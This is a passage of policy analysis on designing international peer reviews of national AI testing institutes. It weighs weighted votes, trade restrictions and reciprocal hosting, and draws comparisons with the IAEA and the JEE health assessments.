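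Proposals for AI bodies often try to keep powerful states involved by offering them more influence, such as weighted votes or permanent board seats. This may persuade them to join, but it doesn't make them accept a review. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the IAEA verifies only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. Trade restrictions would not solve the problem either, because they work only if the largest markets apply them. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could weaken their system or bring it down.

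Requiring every government that sends reviewers to host a review is the best available answer, but if the United States refused, the reviewing teams would lose some of the most experienced testers in the world. Regional reviews, which the Independent Panel suggests for health, would avoid this problem but would lack experts in the regions that most need help. For example, only one member of the International Network is in Africa.

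Some strong states might still volunteer. The United Kingdom took part in the 2015 pilot for the JEE, and AISI has published failures in its own testing. If the United Kingdom, Singapore or France went first, others would find it harder to describe the assessment as rich countries inspecting poor ones. Otherwise, Kenya's four testers could receive a published score while the institutes that ran the joint tests had none.
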